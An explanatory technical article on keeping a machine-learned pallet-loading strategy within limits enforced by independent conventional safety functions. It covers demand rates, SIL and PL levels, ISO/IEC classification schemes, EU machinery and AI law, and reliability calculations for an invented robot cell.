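# Keeping a Machine-Learned Control Strategy Within Limits Set by Independent Safety Functions

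## The pallet robot and the basic ideas of functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when something goes wrong, such as a press stopping when a hand breaks a light beam. Engineers have well-tried methods for designing and checking such systems, but none as well tried for most machine learning, in which an algorithm derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One way around this is to let a learned strategy decide how the machine does its work and leave the fixed limits, such as a maximum weight, to separate conventional safety functions.

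A robot that loads pallets is the simplest example of this arrangement. It comes from ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in January 2021 and the Bureau of Indian Standards later adopted unchanged as *Safety of Machinery* (2024). Clause 4.2.1.1 describes packaging robots that optimise how pieces of randomly different sizes are placed on a skid or pallet, while keeping the finished package within certain dimensions or a certain weight. ISO concludes that there is "no impact on safety" because the learning introduces no hazards beyond those already covered by the protective measures for an ordinary packaging robot.

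That conclusion depends on something the clause omits. If a protective device keeps the package within its limits, the loading strategy determines how often that device has to act. *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock et al., 2021) makes this explicit. Mattiuzzo works at KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, and the three co-authors work at BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety. They agree that the example has no implications for machine safety (their "case 0"), provided that the risk assessment includes demand rates for the downstream safety functions, such as those for weight and size, that the loading strategy cannot exceed. A demand rate is the number of times in a given period that a safety function has to act.

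The strong word "cannot" also appears in the German original, *Sichere Maschinen mit – oder trotz – künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021). A trial month in which the robot seldom overloaded a pallet shows that the strategy did not exceed the rate, but not that it could not. The word is probably not meant absolutely, though, since the same authors define case 0 by what the design rules out "with the reliability required by the risk assessment".

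They put the same condition on another of ISO's examples, a laser cutter that uses 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins to lift finished parts out of sheet metal. The machine learns better ways to free parts that stick. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, but when a part stays stuck, somebody has to go in and clear it. With a poor retrieval strategy, people therefore have to enter the guarded area more often, even though the strategy has no connection to the guards.

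The underlying rule predates machine learning. In *Control systems*, its guidance for the process industry, the British safety regulator HSE asks that failures of control systems, even those with no safety role, should not place demands on the protective system more often than its designers anticipated. This guidance concerns failures, but a learned loading strategy can also raise the demand rate when it works as intended, by producing the fuller pallets its developers wanted.

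### An invented pallet cell

Neither ISO nor the German authors give any numbers for the pallet robot. The cell described here and all its figures are invented for illustration, and the figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

Mixed cartons arrive on a conveyor. A camera measures them, the learned strategy chooses which carton to place next and where, and a robot arm puts it there. The finished pallet rolls over a scale and then through a frame of light beams that checks its size. A crane in the storage aisle beyond the frame then lifts the pallet into a rack. The cell finishes 30 pallets an hour and runs 6,000 hours a year, for a total of 180,000 pallets.

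The racks are rated for 1,000 kg per pallet. This is the *hazard limit*, the physical value above which harm becomes possible. The weight function acts at a measured 980 kg, its *trip point*. The *planning cap*, the weight that the learned strategy is instructed not to exceed, is lower still. The cap cannot ensure safety by itself because the strategy might not follow it, but it does affect how often the weight function has to act.

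Such limits usually guard against two hazards, though ISO does not spell them out. Too much weight can bend a rack beam and, at worst, bring a loaded rack down on someone working beside it. Designers build in a reserve, so a sound rack will not fall at 1,001 kg, but a forklift may have dented an upright and used up that reserve. A carton that overhangs the pallet can catch on an upright or on the crane as the pallet travels, and the carton or the whole load may then drop into the aisle.

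### Following the signal through the cell

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO and IEC's joint technical report on functional safety and AI, repeats the main definitions. *Harm* is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

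The *equipment under control* is the machinery itself, here the arm, the conveyors, the crane and the racks. The *ordinary control system*, which runs the machinery, is treated as separate. It reads the camera, moves the arm and starts the conveyor, and the learned strategy is one part of it. The system's job is to produce full, stable pallets.

A *safety function* has the narrower purpose of bringing the equipment to a safe state, or keeping it there, with respect to one particular hazardous event. An overweight pallet and an oversized pallet are two hazardous events, so the cell has two safety functions, even if both stop the same conveyor. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, recommends defining each function by the event that triggers it, the reaction, and the dangerous part of the machine. For the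 weight function this might read: "A finished pallet that weighs 980 kg or more stops the conveyor before the pallet reaches the storage aisle." Writing out the definition is useful because the function will not do anything the definition omits. This one, for example, does not protect against a light pallet with a carton hanging over the edge.

A sensor detects the event, logic interprets the reading, and an actuator switches the dangerous part into its safe condition. The process industry calls these three stages input elements, logic solver and final elements (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024, *AI and Functional safety*). In the robot cell, load cells under the conveyor measure the weight, a small safety controller compares it with 980 kg, and a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) cuts the power to the conveyor motor. The function depends on all three stages. If the contactor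 has welded shut, the motor keeps its power even when the load cells measure the weight correctly.

The *safe state* is a stationary conveyor with the pallet still outside the aisle. Cutting the power is a common way to reach it because a power failure has the same effect. Apfeld and colleagues say the machine should generally stay in the safe state until the triggering event has ended, and HSE advises against self-resetting trips unless there is a good reason for them. Someone therefore has to remove one or two cartons from the pallet and restart the line by hand.

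*Downstream* (German *nachgelagert*) means that the safety function acts after the learned strategy has made its decision, either on the strategy's output or on the physical result. The scale weighs the actual pallet, so its reading does not depend on whether the strategy misjudged a carton, the camera misread a label or a supplier changed the packaging. Most of the arrangement's appeal is that the people who design the weight function therefore do not need to understand how the strategy makes its decisions.

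Engineers also like such functions to be *hard-wired*, a word with two meanings that are often confused. The supplier Airline Hydraulics uses it for point-to-point wiring, in which each device has its own wires back to a safety relay or safety controller, with no network in between. Control Design's *Machine Safety Update*, a trade article, uses it for relay circuits as opposed to programmable safety systems. The cell's weight function is hard-wired only in the first sense, since its controller runs a program. With a learned strategy, the main concern is any data path from the strategy to the trip point or to the contactor, and separate wiring makes it much easier to show that none exists.

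HSE defines *independence* as the ability of a system to act alone, without relying on other control systems or common utilities and without being influenced by them. For the pallet cell, this means that the safety function shares no sensor, logic, power or data path through which the learned strategy could disable or mislead it. Suppose the designers had left out the scale to save money and had the safety controller add up carton weights from the product database. If the database listed a 14 kg carton at 12 kg, the same error would make the strategy overfill the pallet and the safety function approve it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Process plants normally keep control and safety systems separate to reduce such failures, as The 61508 Association (2017) notes in guidance for buyers of integrated systems.

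Independence stops the strategy from interfering with the scale, but it does not limit how many heavy pallets the strategy sends there.

### Demands and how to count them

A *demand* is an event that requires the safety function to act. If the function is working, it brings the system to the safe state and the plant loses a few minutes. If the function has failed without anyone noticing, an overweight pallet goes into the rack.

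A 985 kg pallet endangers nobody, because the rack can carry 1,000 kg, but it still trips the weight function. In the pallet example, every trip counts as a demand, which is the cautious choice. Apfeld and colleagues likewise count the opening of a lathe's safety door even when the lathe is already at rest, because the same control chain has to operate either way. They also recommend that a designer who does not know the precise demand rate estimate it on the safe side. The rate affects how quickly switches, relays and valves wear out. In one common design, where a circuit tests the safety channel at intervals, the simplified calculation method may require at least a hundred tests for every demand.

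With 180,000 pallets a year, small proportions turn into large counts:

| Share of pallets that trip the weight function | Demands per year | Average running time between demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 180,000 | 1 | 6,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 333 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 33 hours |

The first row matters because functional safety classifies safety functions by how often they are called on, with a threshold of one demand a year. Up to that frequency, a safety function operates in *low demand mode*, and engineers assess it by the average probability that it fails when called on (PFDavg). Above it, the function operates in *high demand mode*, and they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The cell passes the threshold with its second heavy pallet of the year. Even a strategy that packs 99.9 per cent of its pallets below the trip point would cause 180 demands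 a year.

### Random and systematic failure

Safety functions fail in two different ways. *Random failures* come from hardware that wears out or breaks, such as when a load cell cracks or a contactor sticks. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will fail, but large numbers of them fail at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can calculate how likely a failure is. They can also add a second channel in case the first one fails.

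A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like will remove it. If a technician mistakenly sets the trip point to 1,080 kg, every 1,050 kg pallet will pass, and a second scale with the same setting would pass them too. The standards therefore regulate how people specify, program, check and modify a safety function, as well as how reliable its parts are.

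Machine learning fits this division badly. Mattiuzzo and colleagues point out that engineers have so far expected random faults only in hardware and attributed all software failures to systematic causes, and that most machine-learning methods make this scheme untenable. A program without coding errors, running on sound hardware, can still follow a strategy that it learned wrongly. If it keeps learning in operation, that strategy may also change over time. In the pallet cell, the safety functions avoid this problem because they contain nothing learned, but the demand rate is still hard to estimate. An engineer can look up how often a contactor of a given type fails, but there is no such table for how often a loading strategy will produce a pallet of 990 kg.

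### SIL and PL

How reliable a safety function has to be depends on how much risk it must remove. Two graded scales express this. IEC 61508 and its machinery offshoot IEC 62061 use the *Safety Integrity Level* (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 with 4 the most demanding, although level 4 does not occur in machinery. ISO 13849-1 uses the *Performance Level* (PL), from a to e. Machine builders mostly work with the latter: Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, report a survey of 715 people in which 90 per cent used it. The two scales correspond through the frequency of dangerous failures:

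| PL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The designer finds the required PL by asking how severe the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could still get out of the way. If the answers for the weight function led to PL d, the function would have to average less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. At 6,000 operating hours a year, that is less than one in about 167 years. The calculation covers only random hardware failures, so to reach a given level, a function must also meet that level's requirements for software and for avoiding systematic faults.

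IEC is revising the parent standard, IEC 61508, whose published edition dates from 2010. Voting on the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

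## When a learned strategy counts as part of the safety system

The loading strategy in the pallet cell has no safety task. It cannot switch off the scale or move the trip point, but it can affect whether the scale receives one overweight pallet a year or several hundred. Whether that influence matters for safety depends on which classification is used. The ISO report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted lists the robot among examples "without safety implications". Mattiuzzo and colleagues agree with that classification, on one condition. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the joint report on functional safety and AI that the Bureau also republished, distinguishes AI with no effect on a safety function from AI with an indirect effect, such as a change in the demand rate.

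Under TR 5469, the strategy's classification determines whether it may keep learning after delivery and which development methods are acceptable. European law has its own criteria for when an outside body must examine the system.

### One robot, three classifications

ISO compares the learning machine with the same machine without AI. A packaging robot passes this comparison easily, because cartons can be too heavy or stick out too far whether a learned strategy or an ordinary program stacks them, and the same scale and light beams detect them either way. The scope of ISO/TR 22100-5 also makes this result likely, since the document covers only learning applications that act within specific limits and leaves out safety systems that contain AI.

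An ordinary packing program can overload pallets too, and HSE's rule about not overtaxing the protective system applies to it just as much. This supports the view that the demand rate belongs in the risk assessment of every packaging robot, whether or not it uses machine learning. But the rate is harder to establish for a learned strategy. If a program follows fixed rules, an engineer can work through the range of cartons and find the heaviest pallet those rules allow. The engineer can't apply that figure to a strategy that learned its own rules, or apply a figure from this year's learned strategy to next year's.

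Mattiuzzo and colleagues sort machines by what their designers can demonstrate. In case 0, the design prevents the strategy's decisions from affecting safety, directly or indirectly, as reliably as the risk assessment requires. In case 1, the decisions affect safety, but proven methods can assess the strategy. One of their examples is a decision tree, a simple branching model, that monitors an aluminium die-casting plant for faulty sensors and triggers a safe stop. Recognised methods of software quality management apply to it because people can read the model and it does not learn in service.

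Case 2 covers strategies that proven methods cannot yet assess. A strategy falls under case 2a if the machine's design still rules out new risks and any risk above the accepted level, and under case 2b otherwise. The paper treats case 2b as incompatible with the Machinery Directive of 2006, the European law in force when the paper was written.

The word "indirect" in case 0 makes the demand rate relevant, because each extra overweight pallet is one more occasion on which a failed scale could let a heavy load through. If the strategy can exceed the rate in the risk assessment, the robot no longer fits case 0. On a strict reading, it then falls into case 2b because the design no longer rules out a risk above the accepted level, even though ISO considers the machine harmless. Mattiuzzo and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their definitions lead to it.

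A crude way to stay in case 0 is to assume that every pallet will be overweight. A cell that finishes 30 pallets an hour can hardly cause more than 30 demands an hour on the weight function, so the designer can meet the condition without knowing anything about the strategy. However, the weight function then has to withstand far more use than it would get from a strategy that rarely produced overweight pallets.

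TR 5469 grades AI along two axes. One is the *Usage Level*, which describes the role of the AI:

| Usage Level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions, for example a diagnostic aid |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
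| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control |

The other axis is the *Technology Class*, which describes how adequate the available methods are for the AI. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional requirements and tests can cover what they miss. In Class III, no known methods are enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the learned model is more likely to be Class II or III.

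Only levels C and D could apply to the loading strategy. ISO and IEC illustrate level D with a "sandbox" or "hypervisor", software that confines a program to its own part of a computer. This segregation would keep the strategy from rewriting the trip point, but it would not affect the weight of the pallets. The cell therefore also needs behaviour control, the other half of the definition. For this, their report elsewhere suggests a supervising function that holds a system within safe limits. Level D is defensible if something in the design keeps the strategy from raising the number of demands. Otherwise, the robot matches the example for level C almost word for word.

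According to a note in TR 5469, level C includes techniques that clearly provide extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. A loading strategy doesn't reduce risk, so it doesn't fit this description well. But the note only adds to the definition of level C, and the example covers techniques that increase the demand rate as well as those that decrease it.

Levels C and D differ more than their wording suggests. At level D, the ordinary concepts of risk reduction apply to every Technology Class, and the AI may keep learning in operation. At level C, it may learn only during development. A Class II strategy must also meet additional requirements at this level, and for Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of properties and methods when they published the report. A neural network that keeps learning in operation is therefore acceptable at level D but has no recognised way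 to qualify at level C. ISO and IEC present the scheme as an example and do not require its use, but under it, one claim about the demand rate can determine whether such a network is acceptable.

### A sprayer, a laser cutter and two trucks

Another of ISO's harmless examples is a farm sprayer that recognises weeds with cameras and decides how much herbicide each nozzle releases. A cab with a filter or overpressure system protects the driver all the time, whatever the nozzles do. The cab therefore has no demand rate, which is presumably why Mattiuzzo and colleagues put the sprayer in case 0 without any condition about demand rates. The pallet scale, however, protects people only by stopping the conveyor at the right moment, so it matters how often it has to do so.

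The laser cutter is more like the pallet robot. Its guards are also always in place, but people have to get past them when a part jams. ISO describes how the machine keeps trying until a method works, then records that method. A central process compares the data and can pass the results to every machine of the same type. ISO expects this to improve the machines continuously, which should mean fewer jams and fewer reasons to enter. But a bad update could cause more jams and more reasons to enter on all of them at once, long after each owner's risk assessment.

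A jam also differs from an overweight pallet in that it brings a person to the danger. People spend more time near the cutting table when jams are more frequent, and that exposure can raise the required Performance Level. ISO still sees no need for additional measures, but Mattiuzzo and colleagues set the same condition as for the pallet robot.

ISO sees safety implications in a driverless truck that optimises its own navigation in an area without fences. Conventional trucks follow fixed routes, mostly apart from people, whereas this truck sets its own route and speed in an area where people may be anywhere. The additional risks ISO lists are higher speed, harder acceleration, sudden changes of direction, and travel through places without enough clearance. It proposes sensors that detect bystanders and slow or stop the truck, a detection field that adapts to the truck's speed, and a speed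 limit low enough that contact does no harm. ISO considers the ordinary method of risk assessment sufficient when such limits are in place.

Mattiuzzo and colleagues split this example into two cases. Both trucks learn to navigate, and both have protective sensors. In case 2a, a conventional program adjusts the speed to avoid collisions. The truck's navigation affects safety, but engineers can assess the protection by proven methods. In case 2b, machine learning adjusts the speed as well. They object to this truck because nobody can show that its risk is acceptable. They do not claim that it creates new hazards.

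The second truck has two further handicaps, since nobody can interpret or explain its learning method and it continues to learn on the job. The example therefore leaves open which of the three features is decisive. Freezing the model would probably not be enough, because the authors say elsewhere that even strategies that no longer learn can be hard to assess and verify. They name four conditions for accepting such a truck:

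- Developers can follow a recognised method, for example one from a harmonised standard.
- There is a way to check the reliability of the algorithm.
- The safety function reaches its required PL or SIL with the AI included.
- A check after each optimisation step confirms that the limits still hold.

The last condition would be useful for a pallet robot too, even though its strategy performs no safety function.

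TR 5469 does not classify these machines. The right-hand column of the table applies its definitions to them:

| Machine | ISO/TR 22100-5 | Mattiuzzo and colleagues | TR 5469, by its definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet robot | No safety implications | Case 0 if the strategy cannot exceed the assumed demand rate | D if the design controls the demand rate, otherwise C |
| Laser cutter | No safety implications | Case 0 on the same condition | D if the design controls the demand rate, otherwise C |
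| Truck with learned navigation and conventional speed adjustment | Safety implications | Case 2a | C |
| Truck with learned speed adjustment for collision avoidance | Outside the scope | Case 2b | A1 |

All three schemes treat AI inside a protective function as a separate and harder problem, but they differ on AI outside it. The ISO test is whether the learning creates a hazard or risk that existing protection does not address, and the scale already addresses the hazard of an overweight pallet. The other two schemes also count effects on the protection itself, including how often it has to act. Their test is better for the pallet cell, because a scale that works as well as before can still let through more heavy pallets over its lifetime if more of them arrive.

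### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the text as first printed). It defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. The weight function meets this definition, but a strategy for filling pallets ordinarily does not, because its purpose is not protective.

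Annex I lists the products that need a special conformity assessment, the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the legal requirements. Third-party assessment is compulsory for all six entries in Part A, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. Four of the entries are conventional, such as vehicle servicing lifts. Item 5 covers safety components that rely on machine learning for "ensuring safety functions" and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". Item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been placed on the market separately, and limits the special assessment to those systems.

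The third party is a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has put forward for this work. Manufacturers of products in Part B of the annex can instead declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). Harmonised standards are European standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law. Part B includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", so a conventional safety controller like the one behind the pallet scale would belong there when its maker sells it separately. If the maker replaced the controller's fixed comparison with a self-evolving model, the controller would move to Part A.

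The legislators' reasons resemble those of Mattiuzzo and colleagues. The Machinery Regulation mentions the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, and one of its grounds for placing a category in Part A is uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment. But Mattiuzzo and colleagues held that a machine in case 2b did not comply with the old Directive. The new law gives the maker of a truck with learned speed adjustment a route to market through a notified body, though that body faces the same shortage of proven methods.

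Items 5 and 6 do not cover the pallet robot as long as a conventional scale and controller enforce the limits. But suppose the manufacturer justified a less reliable weight function in the risk assessment by citing the strategy's low rate of overweight pallets. The strategy would then contribute to the claimed safety, and its failure would increase the risk. It might then meet the legal definition of a safety function, even if the manufacturer still called it an optimiser.

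#### Models that stop learning

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during development and no longer changes. The certification company Intertek (2025) believes it does, because the model evolved during training and the results appear in operation. It expects that most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements. Recital 55 of the Machinery Regulation, part of the explanatory preamble, exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" that its makers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen neural network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules, so it meets only one of the exemption's two conditions.

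Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the law, since freezing a network does not make it less opaque. It fits less well with the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", which suggests a system that changes itself. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations, including the one for materials handling, raised the lack of a settled meaning with the European Commission and asked it to postpone the AI provisions until at least 24 months after the official guide had settled the interpretation. The guide was still in draft when IBF Solutions described it, and the final version was due in the fourth quarter of 2026.

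#### What Annex III requires of the control system

Even if the learned strategy falls outside Annex I, it can still fall under Annex III, which contains the safety requirements for all machinery. Section 1.2.1 covers control systems in general, not only their safety functions. Point (d) requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. It also bars modifications to "settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by operators, including during the learning phase, where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations. In the pallet cell, this rules out a strategy that learns to raise the trip point from 980 kg to 1,020 kg because production runs more smoothly that way.

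Section 1.2.1 adds three requirements for control systems of machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
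- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

This wording lacks the phrase "ensuring safety functions", which appears in Annex I, so a loading strategy that keeps learning can come under the first and third requirements without being a safety component. The first requirement is not much help with overweight pallets, however, because the robot stacks them inside its movement space, and it is debatable whether doing so lies within its defined task. Section 1.2.1 does not limit how often a control system may call on a safety function.

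The general principles of Annex III come closer to addressing the demand rate. They require the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable as an intended evolution of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. If the pallet robot's strategy is meant to pack more tightly over time, the manufacturer can foresee that more pallets will be near the weight limit, so an assessment that used only the first month's demand rate would be hard to defend.

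Someone who later changes a machine can also legally become its manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation treats a physical or digital change after sale as a *substantial modification* if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. The person responsible must then carry out a new conformity assessment. An integrator who installs a different loading strategy may well meet the first two criteria by increasing the number of overweight pallets. The third depends on whether the existing scale and controller can handle the increase.

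### What the 2026 amendments changed

Until July 2026, machinery was also subject to the EU's AI Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a listed product or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Section A of the Act's Annex I listed machinery, so the high-risk rules applied to it directly. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a possible double burden for AI safety components in machines, with obligations under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

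The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in products listed there. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the subjects these acts must reflect, including risk management, data governance, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

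In the meantime, items 5 and 6 take effect with the rest of the Machinery Regulation in January 2027, because the Omnibus did not change them. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show conformity with the new AI requirements. No AI standards for machinery existed in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

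#### Is an optimiser a safety component?

The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to the AI Act that bear on the pallet robot. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system does not qualify as a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of such things as "performance optimisation", automation or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), however, it does qualify if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so the provider's stated purpose alone does not decide whether a system is a safety component.

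Whether the pallet robot's strategy counts as a safety component depends largely on whether its failure is assessed with or without the scale. It makes more sense to count the independent safety functions as present, in which case a single overweight pallet stops before the aisle and endangers nobody. Without the scale, a wildly wrong strategy could overload a rack and the exception would apply, but on that reading almost any AI that controls a powerful machine would be a safety component, and Article 6(1a) would exempt little. A strategy that produced hundreds of overweight pallets, far more than the risk assessment allowed for, would be a harder case, and neither paragraph mentions how often a safeguard has to act.

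Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) of the AI Act probably still matter for machinery, but only indirectly. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) keeps only a short list of provisions in force. The list includes Article 6(1) but not Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), so a literal reading would exclude them. However, Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation, including paragraph 1", so it helps to define "safety component", a term that Article 6(1) uses. The delegated acts for machinery will cover AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). To determine whether those acts cover a particular machine, one must therefore first decide whether its AI is a safety component.

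An ordinary pallet cell with conventional safety functions should fall outside the high-risk category in any case. It appears in neither part of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, so it does not meet the other condition of Article 6(1), that the law requires a third-party assessment. Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) matter more for a machine that needs a notified body for other reasons. For example, if a vehicle servicing lift used a learned program to save energy, they could determine whether that program was high-risk AI.

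#### For and against

With the move to Section B, the legislators mainly wanted to simplify the rules for AI in machinery and avoid overlaps between the two laws while keeping a consistent level of protection. EUROGIP notes that a manufacturer should, in principle, no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. It says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but adds that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

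The trade unions' best-documented objection is to industry's earlier request to postpone items 5 and 6. In November 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation argued that a delay would create more uncertainty and more machines that break the rules. According to IBF Solutions, the confederation considered assessment by a notified body crucial wherever AI performs a safety function. The industry associations dropped their AI request from a revised paper in early 2026 without giving a reason.

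The Omnibus keeps that safeguard, so the unions' argument does not count directly against the Omnibus, but a related concern does. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already law and have a set start date, whereas the equivalent requirements for machinery depend on acts that the Commission still has to adopt. If those acts are weaker or late, a notified body will still examine a learned safety function, but against fewer AI-specific requirements.

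### Newer standards and the American approach

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification from it, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The parts were still drafts in 2025. For the pallet robot, it matters whether the requirements keep the distinction between levels C and D, and what evidence a developer must provide to claim level D. ISO's shorter report on machinery still had its 2021 wording when the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it in August 2024.

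In the United States, the main reference for industrial robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national version of the international robot standards ISO 10218-1 and ISO 10218-2. It is voluntary and has no equivalent of Europe's compulsory assessment of learned safety functions. The engineering task in the pallet cell is much the same in both places, because the weight function must be reliable enough for the risk it reduces. In Europe, giving that function to a self-evolving model also requires assessment by a notified body, which is one more reason to keep the scale and its controller conventional.

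## How the demand rate enters the risk calculation

If the scale in the pallet cell fails without anyone noticing, the number of heavy pallets that reach the racks depends on how many the strategy sends and how long the fault stays hidden. Engineers include the demand rate in some of their calculations and leave it out of others, depending on whether it is above or below one demand a year.

### Low demand and high demand

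A safety function can operate in low demand, high demand or continuous mode. In continuous mode, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, like a controller that holds a robot below a speed limit whenever it moves. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) describe all three modes in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*.

A function that sits idle can be broken for months without consequence, so the useful figure is the probability that it is broken when a demand comes. A function that faces constant demands turns almost any dangerous failure into a hazardous event, so the useful figure is how often it fails. Lundteigen and Rausand give this explanation in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. IEC 61508 has a scale for each figure, and Intertek (2026) reproduces both from the 2010 edition:

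| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year, so the two scales nearly agree at the boundary of one demand a year. For example, a function that fails on one demand in ten and receives one demand a year fails about 0.1 times a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

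If the designer has set a maximum frequency of harm and nothing else protects people when the function fails, the quantity that must stay below that maximum is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg in low demand mode, and PFH alone in high demand mode. Lundteigen and colleagues note that the demand rate affects the required PFDavg but not the required PFH.

Machine builders normally work with PFH. The main part of IEC 62061 covers only high and continuous demand, and ISO/TR 13849-3, a March 2026 report on calculating PFH, assumes at least one demand a year. A designer who follows these documents could easily conclude that the way the strategy loads its pallets stops mattering after the first demand of the year. Whether that is right depends on what happens after the scale misses a pallet.

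### One scale, tested once a year

The simplest weight function has one set of load cells, one controller and one contactor, and no circuit that checks them. Engineers call this a *single channel*. It fails dangerously at a constant rate, L, and each failure stays hidden until a periodic *proof test* reveals it. In the pallet cell, a technician could do this test every T years by sending a known load of more than 980 kg over the scale and checking whether the conveyor stops. Overweight pallets arrive at random, D times a year on average. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the test finds every failure and that repairs take no time.

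At a time t after a proof test, the probability that the channel has failed is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is very close to Lt when failures are rare. The probability therefore climbs from zero to LT just before the next test, and its average is half of that:

PFDavg = LT/2

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe PFDavg as the average fraction of time the function is down. The channel fails in a given interval with probability LT, on average halfway through, and then stays down for the remaining T/2. The average fraction of downtime is therefore LT/2, the same result as before.

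If nobody notices the fault before the proof test, every demand in the meantime goes unprotected:

Unprotected demands per year = D × LT/2

Now suppose that the first unprotected demand reveals the fault and somebody repairs it at once. One failure can then cause at most one harmful event. If the channel fails with a time u left until the next test, the probability of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−Du). The failure can happen at any point in the interval with equal probability, so u can be anything from 0 to T. Averaging over these values and multiplying by the failure rate gives:

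Harmful events per year = L × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

For the pallet cell, let L be 0.02 a year, or one dangerous failure in 50 years, and let T be one year. PFDavg is then 0.01, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. These values, like the rest of the cell, are invented. The next table shows both results under the cautious assumption that every missed demand leads to a harmful event.

| Demands per year | Fault stays hidden until the proof test | First missed demand reveals the fault |
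|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0043 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 180 | 1.8 | 0.0199 |

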